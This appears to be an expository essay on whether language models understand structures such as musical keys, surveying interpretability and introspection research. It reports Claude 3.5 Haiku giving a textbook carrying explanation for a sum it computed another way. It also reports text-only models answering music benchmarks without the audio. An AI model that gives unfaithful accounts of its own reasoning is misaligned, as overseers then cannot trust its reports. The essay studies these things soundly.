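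Researchers can also look for the rule inside the network. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines a "Fourier fraction", the share of the variation in a network's features that depends only on $a + b$. The pairs (7, 7) and (9, 5) both add up to 2 modulo 12, so features that depend only on the sum have the same values for both pairs, and their Fourier fraction is 1. Features unrelated to the sum would average about $1/(p+1)$, or 1/13 for twelve notes.

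Experiments on modular addition show that a network can memorise its examples and later learn a rule, while its training score stays perfect throughout. They don't show that a large language model does the same, because the networks in these experiments learn only one task, from bare numbers. Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama adds months without using its circular representation of the months.

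### Music questions answered without the music

Shortcuts are easy to expose in tests about music recordings, because researchers can withhold the recordings. Without them, a model should get about 25% of four-option questions right.

*MuChoMusic* (2024) introduced 1,187 such questions. A language model wrote them from people's descriptions of recordings, and human listeners checked them. The best of five audio models scored 51.4%. The researchers then replaced each recording with white noise or a different track, and only two of the five models did significantly worse.

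Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are you really listening?*, gave the same questions to 11 language models without any audio. Eight of them scored above 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. On a question about which instrument begins the piece, Llama 3.1 70B ruled out "rueful tune" because it isn't an instrument, reasoned that songs often open with an acoustic guitar, and answered correctly. Its reasoning was sensible and drew on real knowledge of music, but used nothing from the recording.

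Zang and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with ones that a small text-only model was likely to choose. The accuracy of text-only models fell to about chance, as did that of audio models given noise instead of the recording.

Careful writing by experts doesn't solve the problem. For *HumMusQA* (2026), Weck, Puentes and colleagues had three music theorists write 320 questions by hand and try to make all the answer options seem equally likely. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 42.7% from the text alone, and 55.9% with the recordings. On the 55 or so questions classed as hardest, it scored 50.0% without the music and 50.5% with it. With so few questions, those two figures are rough, but there is no sign that hearing the music helped.

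Current models do better, but they are also better at guessing. *PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 questions about short piano passages. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the questions and answers from teachers' commentary in piano videos, and one of the researchers then checked them, favouring wrong options that had misled another model. Without any music, models scored between 41.2% and 63.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest of these scores, rose to 80.4% when given audio of the passages. GPT-6 Astra rose from 56.8% to 93.2% when given the notes as text. Gemini 3.7 Flash rose only from 62.0% to 63.6% when given synthesised piano sound.

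The gain over the no-music score shows that the music affected the answers, but not which features of the music the model used. The recording itself may allow shortcuts. For instance, a model that recognises a famous piece can answer from what it has read about it, which is presumably why *MUB* (2026) masks the identity of its recordings. A high no-music score also does not prove that a model ignores the music when it has it, since the model could be able to reach the same answer either from the music or without it.

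### A circle made from word counts

A model that has learned true statistics of text is harder to fault, because it can pass all of these tests. Karkada and colleagues explain how such statistics can produce a circle. Their theory concerns word embeddings. For two words $i$ and $j$, they measure how far the pair exceeds chance:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

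Here $P_{ij}$ is how often the two words appear near each other, and $P_i P_j$ is how often they would if they were unrelated. Methods such as word2vec in effect find the strongest patterns in this table, called its leading eigenvectors. A word's coordinates are its values in those patterns, each multiplied by the square root of the pattern's strength, or eigenvalue.

The circle follows from one assumption, that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between the two items. In an invented example to show why, twelve keys are numbered in order of fifths, so that C is 0, G is 1, D is 2 and F is 11. Each key has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each neighbour and 0 to all the others.

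An eigenvector of this table is a list of twelve values, one per key, with a special property. If each value is replaced by itself plus half of each neighbour's value, the whole list is simply multiplied by one number, the eigenvalue. Try the cosines of 0, 30, 60 degrees and so on. C has the value 1, and its neighbours G and F have 0.866 each. The new value for C is

$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.866 + 0.5 \times 0.866 = 1.866$$

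For G, the same step gives 0.866 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.616, which is again 1.866 times the old value. In general, a wave that goes round the keys $k$ times has the eigenvalue

$$\lambda_k = 1 + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{12}\right)$$

The eigenvalue for $k = 0$ is 2, but its pattern gives every key the same value, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The next eigenvalue is 1.866, shared by a cosine and a sine with $k = 1$. Using these two as coordinates places key $j$ at an angle of $30j$ degrees, and the twelve keys form the circle of fifths.

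The overall shape of the circle comes entirely from relations between neighbours. The table gave C the same similarity, 0, to both D and F♯, yet D ends up 60 degrees from C and F♯ ends up opposite it, 180 degrees away. The order of the keys also comes from the table, since the same sums with semitone neighbours would give the semitone circle. The circle is only part of the arrangement. The leading pair makes up 3.73 of the 10 units of strength that remain after the constant pattern, and the rest bends the keys out of a flat circle in ways that Karkada and colleagues call ripples.

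They found the predicted shapes for the months in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. To simulate removing sentences that mention two months, they set every month–month entry in the table of counts to the value expected by chance and recomputed the embeddings. They did not retrain a language model on shorter text.

The months still formed a circle in the right order (May was left out because it is also a verb). The information about their order came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more with December than with August, and "beach", which appears more with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

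### Whether such a circle is only surface

There is good evidence that some features of these structures come from the text and how it is tokenised, rather than from time or geography. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the historical years lie along a smooth curve, with kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss them. Gemma 2 2B places 1735, 1835 and 1935 closer together than it should because it processes years digit by digit. Its strongest pattern for the American states separates two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Similarly, if every textbook had copied the same wrong order of musical keys, a model trained on those books would presumably learn the wrong circle, regardless of how the music sounded.

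Another experiment by Bradshaw and colleagues suggests that a model can learn words about music and the notes themselves without connecting the two. They trained a base version of Qwen 3.5 9B on piano lessons, with the teachers' words and the notes they played both written as text. When the words and notes were kept in their original order, the trained model scored 10.4 percentage points higher on PianoBench with the notes than without them. When the same words and notes were put in separate documents for training, having the notes did not improve the model's score.

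However, the months test is evidence against the idea that a circle derived from word counts is merely about words. If the months keep their order without any direct comparison between them, the simplest explanation is that the season affects what people write about in December, and the counts reflect this. The connection between the seasons and the model is indirect, but so is the connection between Bach and a student who learns harmony from a book.

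Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that the phrase "pattern-matching" is correct but doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. The doctor has to know whether the model matches superficial features of medical language or a pattern that "tracks the underlying structure of the domain", and the phrase covers both.

Their distinction seems right, and it means that a circle's origin in word counts doesn't refute premise 2. Evidence that the circle follows the words where they differ from the music would count against it. For example, F♯ major and G♭ major have different names but sound the same on a piano. Writers often list the keys in a row from six flats (G♭) to six sharps (F♯), and the theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts an open curve for a row with two ends. A model that mainly reflects spelling might therefore keep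 F♯ and G♭ far apart, while one that tracks the sound should put them in the same place.

The months test would also be easy to repeat for keys. Someone could blank out the counts for every pair of key names and see whether phrases such as "one sharp", or the names of instruments and pieces, restored the circle of fifths. If they didn't, the circle would probably depend on passages that list or compare keys.

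### Tests that change the case

Testing on new examples is the usual response to all these doubts, but it rules out only plain memorisation and overfitting. Stronger tests preserve the musical relations in a problem and change everything else.

Transposition is the most natural test for memorised chord progressions. A researcher gives the model the chords C, F and G, asks which chord would close the phrase, and then repeats the question with F♯, B and C♯. A model that has memorised common progressions should do worse in F♯ major, because fewer people write in that key. Equal success suggests that the model uses the relations between the chords, though it might first translate everything into C major, and it may have no internal representation of the circle of fifths. The test also fails if the training data already contained every piece in every key, as with the chord embeddings trained on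 transposed music.

A question about an invented tuning system is further from textbook material. For example, the octave could be divided into 13 equal steps, with two notes counted as neighbours if they are 5 steps apart. The neighbours of note 4 would then be 9 and 12. A model can't get that answer by reciting the circle of fifths. But a model that can reason in writing will add and subtract 5, so a correct answer shows that it can apply the rule but isn't evidence of whether its activations contain a circle.

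Researchers can also shuffle the names of musical keys. For example, they can tell the model that "E" now means C and "A♭" now means G, then ask which key is a fifth above "E". The correct answer is "A♭", but the usual answer in ordinary text is B. A model that answers B is following the usual associations of the names. This doesn't prove that it hasn't learned how the keys are related, because people make the same mistake.

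The most controlled test of this sort hides a new structure in the prompt. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, placed 36 common words, such as "apple" and "car", at random on a six-by-six grid, so training text could not have revealed the layout. They gave Gemma-2-27B only the words met on a random walk between neighbouring squares. The test walks were five words long, and no run of four words from them had appeared earlier.

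Early in the prompt, the model gave neighbouring and non-neighbouring words similar scores. With up to about a thousand words of context, it clearly favoured the neighbours. In one condition the test walk had already appeared once, and this made almost no difference (about a tenth of a standard deviation), so the model wasn't just copying an earlier passage.

Hosseini and colleagues' result is weaker than their conclusion that the model consults a learned representation of the grid. A six-by-six grid has 60 links between squares, so a walk of a thousand steps crosses each link about 17 times. A model that only kept a list of which words had followed which would therefore pass the test without representing the grid. The path of the model's activations also became straighter as its predictions improved, but the researchers did not intervene to test whether one depends on the other.

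The researchers designed a second version with unseen transitions, so a model cannot succeed on them by memorising a list of word pairs. This version has 16 squares, and each stands for a category, such as animals or food, that contains four words. The walk moves between categories, and at each step the model sees one word from the current category. Some pairs of words from neighbouring squares appear only in the test. To expect one of these pairs, a model has to infer that the categories are neighbours.

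Even success on this test would not show that the model has learned a grid, because it could succeed with only a list of 24 links between categories. In a harder test, researchers would withhold every crossing between one pair of neighbouring squares. If the model still expected the missing link from the positions of the surrounding squares, it would be using the shape of the grid.

### The Manhattan taxi dispute

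Researchers have disagreed most sharply about whether models learn surface regularities or underlying structure in the case of a street map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a line of text with an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-west. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some noise, and a third on random walks through the streets. No model was given the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

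All three models did very well by the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Vafa and colleagues argue that legal moves prove little. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move without using any information about the board.

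The researchers therefore looked at longer sequences. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The model trained on random walks scored 0.50 out of 1 on a measure of consistency with this rule, and the other two scored 0.10 or less. The researchers also drew a street map from the random-walk model's routes, and it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

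A few mistakes in a model's routes could distort the map reconstructed from them, even if the model had learned the streets correctly. To test this, Vafa and colleagues added random errors, at the same rate, to routes from the real map. The map reconstructed from those routes looked much more like Manhattan than the ones from the models' routes. The researchers also forced detours by replacing some moves with the legal move the model rated least likely. When they replaced a tenth of the moves, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 6% of its rides legally. The model trained on random walks did much better, but completed only 51% when they replaced three quarters of the moves. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

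Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found a map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Separate probes correctly identified which intersection a street leads to in 89.2% of cases, at intersections left out of the probes' training.

The model also uses this map. In one experiment, the researchers subtracted the activation pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for a different intersection, next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the move that would reach the destination from that intersection. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it 8% of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections instead.

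Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the model's strange errors to how it represents its position on the map. It encodes more than 4,500 intersections in a space of roughly 244 dimensions, so their patterns overlap. When a long ride is still far from its destination, which is very rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. The model then offers moves that would be legal somewhere else. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so weak localisation may not fully explain the errors.

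They also explain the poor score on pairs of routes. In all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had placed both routes at the same, correct intersection. The failures came later, on the difficult continuations. The model's errors cluster on the hardest rides rather than occurring at random, which probably also explains why the comparison with random errors misled Vafa and colleagues.

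Surface regularities still shape this map. Intersections that allow the same moves have similar patterns, which is useful because a model that confuses two of them will usually still make a legal move. Beckmann and colleagues also followed a smaller random-walk model through training and found that it learned which moves were legal before it could reliably tell intersections apart. A critic who examined this smaller model early in training could fairly have said that it had only learned which directions tend to be allowed.

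Neither side is clearly right, because the three models differ. The random-walk model has a good map, even though its routes produced the impossible flyovers. Vafa and colleagues were right that this model is fragile but wrong about the reason. Their conclusion largely stands for the two models trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify, to the same standard, only 17.1% of the intersections in the model trained on noisy routes and 12.7% in the one trained on exact shortest routes. The latter therefore has hardly any map, even though it found the shortest route 97% of the time.

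## Accuracy: whether the description matches the mechanism

To test premise 3, that the model's self-description matches structure S, researchers need to know both how the model does a task and how it says it does it. They rarely know both, and for musical keys in a language model they know neither, so the best evidence comes from arithmetic.

### Carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two parallel pathways. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

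When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9). Schools teach this method, but the model had not used it. The researchers traced how the model produced the 95 within this longer conversation and found the same pathways as before.

The model's answers alone could not have revealed the mismatch, and even a wrong answer might not have helped. If the rough estimate had been too low, at 88, the model would presumably have answered 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry.

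The description is partly right. Like most people, the model has memorised what 6 and 9 add up to, or at least the last digit, and it uses this. But the description is wrong about the tens, the step that distinguishes carrying from other ways of adding. In the school method, the tens can't be finished until the ones have been added, because that is where the carried 1 comes from. The model instead estimates the size of the sum without waiting for the result of any other step.

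Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add because training adjusted its weights towards correct answers. If that's right, a model's description of its method will tend to be accurate only when it happens to use the textbook method.

A teacher who asks a pupil "How did you get that?" usually wants to see valid working rather than a report on the pupil's brain. The model may have understood the question in this way and answered it well. The published example is also only one exchange about one sum. A better test would ask explicitly about the internal process, offer several possible methods to choose from, and repeat this over many sums.

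### How far to trust the tracing

Judging a model's description of itself to be inaccurate requires a reliable account of the mechanism. Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks using 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as "this number ends in 6".

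For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then discard the weak connections and group similar features by hand. This produces an attribution graph, which is like a wiring diagram for that prompt. To find out what each feature in the addition graph responds to, they record its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, a feature for sums near 92 shows up as a diagonal band when its activity is plotted on a grid with one number on each axis.

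The diagram describes an imitation of the model, which doesn't reproduce the original exactly. It also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moves from one token to another. The researchers report that their diagrams give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish are the successes.

The researchers therefore check their graphs by intervening in the original model, and one such check supports the last-digit pathway. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text that contains no sums, including an academic citation. There, the model was predicting the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, which has the expected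 last digit because 9 + 9 is 18. This result would be surprising if the graph were badly wrong about the feature's role.

### Three descriptions of adding months

Feucht and colleagues' work on Llama-3.1-8B also supports this picture, using a different model and a different method. They showed that the model adds months as ordinary numbers, and found that most of the adding depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the MLP at layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. By the researchers' criterion, 16 of the 28 also matter for adding months.

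The neurons form groups, and each group represents the sum as an angle on a circle of size 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. If the sum is 14, its position on the circle of 2 shows that it is even, and its position on the circle of 10 shows that it ends in 4. The larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude, where some components determine the last digit and others the approximate size of the sum.

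Suppose someone asks Llama which month is eight months after June, and it correctly answers February. They then ask how it worked this out. We can use results from Feucht and colleagues to check the accuracy of three explanations the model might give, although the researchers did not ask it for explanations.

| Possible self-description | Does the model have such a structure? | Is this how it gets February? |
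|---|---|---|
| "I go round a circle of months" | Yes, at the word "June" | No |
| "I count forward from June" | It has the order of the months | No |
| "I convert to numbers and add" | Yes | Yes, as far as researchers have traced it |

The best evidence that the model does not add months on a circle comes from sums that differ by twelve. On a circle of months, 9 and 21 are the same point, because both mean September. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that held the result in questions about months and copied it into plain addition problems. The model then output different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, so at layer 18 it still represents a difference that a circle of months would have erased. The researchers could not reliably find the circle at the token where the model produces its answer until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

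The model combines the starting month and the number of months in a single step at layer 18, rather than counting forward through July, August and so on.

If Llama said "I go round a circle of months", an evaluator would have to find out which circle its answer depended on to judge whether this description was accurate. The evaluator might find the twelve months on a circle inside the model and consider the description confirmed. But they might also find that the neurons doing the addition use circles that are not circles of twelve.

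The description "I convert to numbers and add" is accurate but incomplete. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama gets from 14 to February, and they warn that other models may do the calculation differently.

All of this applies to answers that a model gives without first writing out its steps. If it first writes "June is month 6, 6 + 8 = 14, 14 − 12 = 2", its description can refer to those steps, and anyone can check the description against them. The written steps still don't show how the model carried out each one.

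### What a model can put into words

A model may misdescribe its method because it has learned the wrong thing to say, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest, or because it has no way of putting the method into words, even if it had learned to try. Gurnee and colleagues present evidence relevant to the second explanation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. They argue that a model can report and reason with only a small part of what it represents, and that much of its processing runs without that part. The title refers to a theory of the human brain in which information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "workspace" that many processes can read. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

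They began by looking for whatever a model is ready to say. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. They calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much a small change in the earlier activation would change the final one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of this over many positions in a thousand pieces of text. $J_\ell$, combined with the model's usual step for turning final activations into words, gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the earlier activation in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Because of the averaging, the method picks out words the model could say in a suitable context, including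 many it never does say.

Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. They use the name J-space for the part of the activations that a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most, can make up. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main ones tested what happens when this small part changes:

- **Reporting.** They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model said it, and swapping in the direction for "Rugby" made the model say "Rugby". In a wider test they split each concept's activation pattern in two. Swapping the part inside J-space, typically 6–7% of the pattern's variation, put the new item among the model's five likeliest answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 5% of the time.
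- **Holding in mind.** They told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As it copied, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven".
- **Reasoning.** They had the model complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 such questions.

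Their experiment on line breaks is more directly about what a model can't describe. To continue a passage whose lines are roughly equal in length, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. Sonnet 4.5 did this well, but the lens showed no numbers while it read the passage. The researchers then applied a swap that would turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties, and the model still broke the line in the same place.

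When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the lens readings, and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed its answer to 65. They found this pattern across eleven passages.

The model can state the length of a line correctly, but it gets that answer by a different route from the one that decides where the line breaks, so the stated number may not have guided the break. Similarly, a model might use relations between keys whenever it writes chords, but bring them into J-space only when someone asks about keys.

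The researchers also switched off the most active directions in J-space over a range of layers. The model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer factual multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell close to zero under the strongest version of this intervention. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then refer back to the intermediate results in the text.

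### What this implies for addition and for keys

When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. A model like this might be able to report truthfully that it went through 21 and 42, but the readings don't show how it got from 4 and 17 to 21. Nobody has shown that the rough estimate and the last-digit rule lie outside J-space, though that would explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't mention them. The evidence on numbers is weak. In a test of whether one swap would carry over to several questions, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and swaps of number words were among the least successful. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or may represent them in directions that don't line up with the number words.

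The Opus experiment only partly updates the 36+59 case, because it examines a newer model's steps but not what the model says about them. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) still rely on the 2025 case for the mismatch between method and report, and they describe the mismatch as not yet sufficiently documented. So it is unclear whether 2026 models would describe their addition more accurately. Repeating the test is also harder now because the example is well known. A newer model may have read that Claude estimates the sum and works out the last digit, and could recite that instead of the school method.

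Musical keys pose a further difficulty because the lens shows single words that are active at a given moment, while a circle of keys is a lasting relation among twelve representations. A model reading a piece in C major might have "C" and "G" in J-space but nothing there that represents the whole circle. It could perhaps infer the circle from which keys tend to come up together, but otherwise it could rely only on what it had read.

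Much of this depends on how well the J-space findings hold up. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the invited reviews, tried to reproduce them on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda's team got weak but positive results for reports and moderate ones for holding a concept in mind. The arithmetic experiment failed, possibly because the team made a mistake or because Qwen is a weaker model. For questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the questions may have been too easy to require the step. Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory overwhelming.

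In another review, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that models have some representations they can report and reason with, but doubt that these form one unified system. They point out that the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so it was likely to find influential ones whether or not they form one system. It also misses any concept that takes more than one token to name.

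Another problem is how to define "automatic". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that automatic processing could be defined as whatever doesn't need J-space, which would make it almost trivially true that models can't report it. The line-break experiment avoids this problem because it compares two uses of the same information.

Premise 3 requires only that some of what a model uses is available for report and some isn't, which the reviewers broadly accept. This doesn't show that a model describes the available part reliably. Anthropic claims in its public summary that if someone asks Claude what it is thinking about, "it will tell you what's in the J-space." The experiments don't support a claim that strong. Lindsey tested whether models notice concepts that researchers have injected, and called their introspective awareness "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

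### People misreport their reasons too

People also describe themselves inaccurately. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Nearly all denied that position could have affected them.

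Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations of their own behaviour with the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation, and found that the two were often much the same. They concluded that people asked why they did something tend to rely on common beliefs about what usually causes what, and are right when those beliefs happen to fit. Lindsey and colleagues propose something close to this for Claude, with the textbook method of addition in place of common beliefs.

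Later work narrowed the conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants in many of the experiments had seen only one version of the situation, so they could not tell what difference a change would have made. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people report quite accurately on what they are attending to if they think aloud during a task, but much less accurately when asked afterwards to explain why they did something. Dehaene and Naccache draw on that work in saying that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought. They also cite research on choice blindness, in which people choose one of two photographs, are secretly handed the other, and often explain why they preferred the one they were handed.

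Models compare less favorably with people on addition. Many adults who add 36 and 59 in their heads carry the one slowly enough to notice it, so they can report it correctly. If asked how they know that 6 and 9 make 15, most would probably say they just know. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a step-by-step account of a calculation it had not done step by step, and "I just know" would have been closer to the truth.

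### Does a wrong description count against understanding addition?

The model's reply about 36+59 is a false account of how it computed the answer, but the mathematics is correct, and anyone who follows the steps will see why the answer has to be 95. The model gave a sound justification for an answer it had reached another way. People do this too. A chess player may see a good move at once and only then work out why it is good, and nobody would conclude from this that the player doesn't understand chess.

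The false description is therefore evidence about the model's self-knowledge, but it is little evidence about its grasp of addition. Where the model succeeds and fails at addition is a better guide to that. Claude uses the same last-digit feature in sums and in journal citations, which counts in its favour because it shows that the model recognises when a problem calls for addition without being told.

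Llama's mistakes with the calendar are evidence against its understanding. It answered 82% of questions about months correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most of its errors came when the answer passed December. With longer intervals, it often had the right sum but gave the wrong month. For example, twenty months after October is June, and the sum is 30 (10 for October plus 20). When Llama got questions like this wrong, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct sum 63% of the time. Llama could add, but it often failed to use the fact that the months repeat every twelve, and an accurate description of its method would not have made up for that.

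Someone might object that a model whose explanations are unconnected to its performance can't understand either. That depends on whether understanding requires explanations and performance to draw on the same knowledge, which is the subject of premise 5.

Similarly, a model could be wrong about how it arranges musical keys and still use the circle of fifths correctly when it writes or analyses music.

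## Grounding: what causes an accurate description

Suppose a language model does keep the twelve keys on a circle of fifths, uses that circle, and says "I place the keys on a circle, with neighbours a fifth apart". The description is accurate. Premise 4 also requires that the circle be part of the reason the model gave it. A model could arrive at this sentence in at least five ways:

- It could adapt what music books say about the keys.
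- It could adapt what people have written about language models. Researchers have published circles of months and chords found inside models, and a model trained on recent text may have picked up that models like itself keep such things on circles.
- It could infer the arrangement from its own output. If it has just written a piece that moves from C major to G major and then to D major, it can read the piece back and conclude that it treats those keys as neighbours.
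- Training may have stored the sentence as a fact about the model, for instance because its developers wrote examples of how it should talk about itself.
- It could have access to the circle, meaning that some process in the model responds to how the keys are arranged and produces words that fit.

All five produce the same true sentence, so researchers can't tell them apart by checking that sentence against the model's activations. They differ in what would happen if the arrangement were different, for example if researchers could put the model's keys into semitone order and leave everything else alone.

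| Source of the description | What the model would say afterwards |
|---|---|
| Text about music | Circle of fifths |
| Text about language models | Circle of fifths |
| Its own output | Semitone order, once it has written music that reveals the change |
| A stored fact | Circle of fifths |
| Access to the structure | Semitone order |

Nobody can yet change a language model's keys so cleanly. Researchers could instead retrain the model until its keys are in a new order, but this is a weaker test, because retraining might also teach the model a new sentence about itself. The description would then change along with the structure, but the structure would not have caused the change. Several of the experiments below have this weakness.

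### What counts as looking inward

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state has to meet before it demonstrates "introspective awareness":

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state it describes.
3. Internality: that influence does not pass through the model's own written output.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model has registered a fact about its state, and does not just turn the state into words.

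A model does not meet the internality requirement if it infers from its own strange earlier replies that someone has bypassed its safety training, because anyone who read those replies could infer the same thing.

A model's description of itself can be accurate and have an internal cause without meeting the fourth condition. Suppose experimenters stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then add the word it is most likely to say. The model did not need to represent the fact that it was thinking about love before the last word. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

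*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the same point with an imaginary program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program would detect tampering reliably, but it wouldn't monitor its own states in any richer sense.

Other researchers use different criteria for introspection. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a causal link between the state and the report is enough. Siyuan Song and colleagues objected that this criterion is too weak. By their definition, as Singh and colleagues summarise it, a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than anything an outsider could achieve with the same or less computation. The two groups disagree about a model that estimates its own "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. A model can judge its temperature from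 how odd its writing looks. This involves a causal link, because the temperature caused the oddness, but another reader of the same text could make the same judgement.

For a model's description of itself to be grounded, it must be causally linked to the state it describes. A link to just any internal state is not enough, because, as *How I stopped being sure*, a forum essay, points out, everything a language model writes depends on its internal states. If developers retrained a model to refuse requests with "I don't feel comfortable" instead of "I can't help with this", the new wording would depend on the model's activations exactly as much as the old wording did.

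Song's definition has a different problem with the circle of fifths. Anyone who has opened a music textbook would easily guess that a model arranges the keys in that circle, so a model could read the arrangement directly from its own activations and still do no better than an outsider. Doing better than outsiders is good evidence of grounding, but a model that doesn't may still have given a grounded description. A fairer test would use a detail that outsiders get wrong, such as a minor key that this model represents in an unexpected place.

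Singh and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Alex Byrne the view that people often learn about their own minds by looking outward. To find out whether you believe it will rain, you consider whether it will rain. A model could likewise answer the question about keys by considering how the keys are related. This would reveal what the model believes, because a model that concludes that the keys form a circle has come to believe it, in whatever sense models have beliefs. But it wouldn't reveal the model's internal structure, because the model could store "the keys form a circle" as a sentence and keep the keys themselves in a list.

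### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Researchers can rule out text as the source of a model's self-description by giving the model a trait that no text describes. Jan Betley and colleagues did this in 2025 by training models further on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although the examples contained only choices and the prompt didn't hint at the answer. However, attitude to risk is a broad trait, and the training that produced it may also have made the models more likely to describe themselves that way.

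Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, replaced the broad trait with hundreds of random numbers. They invented 100 tasks in which a character chooses between two options, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. The options in each task differed in five respects, and the researchers gave each of these a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. The character always picks the option with the higher total

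$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the option's value in that respect, on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A flat with 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area scores 72 − 20 = 52, and one with 0.5 and 0.9 scores 40 − 36 = 4. If the flats are otherwise equal, Macbeth takes the first.

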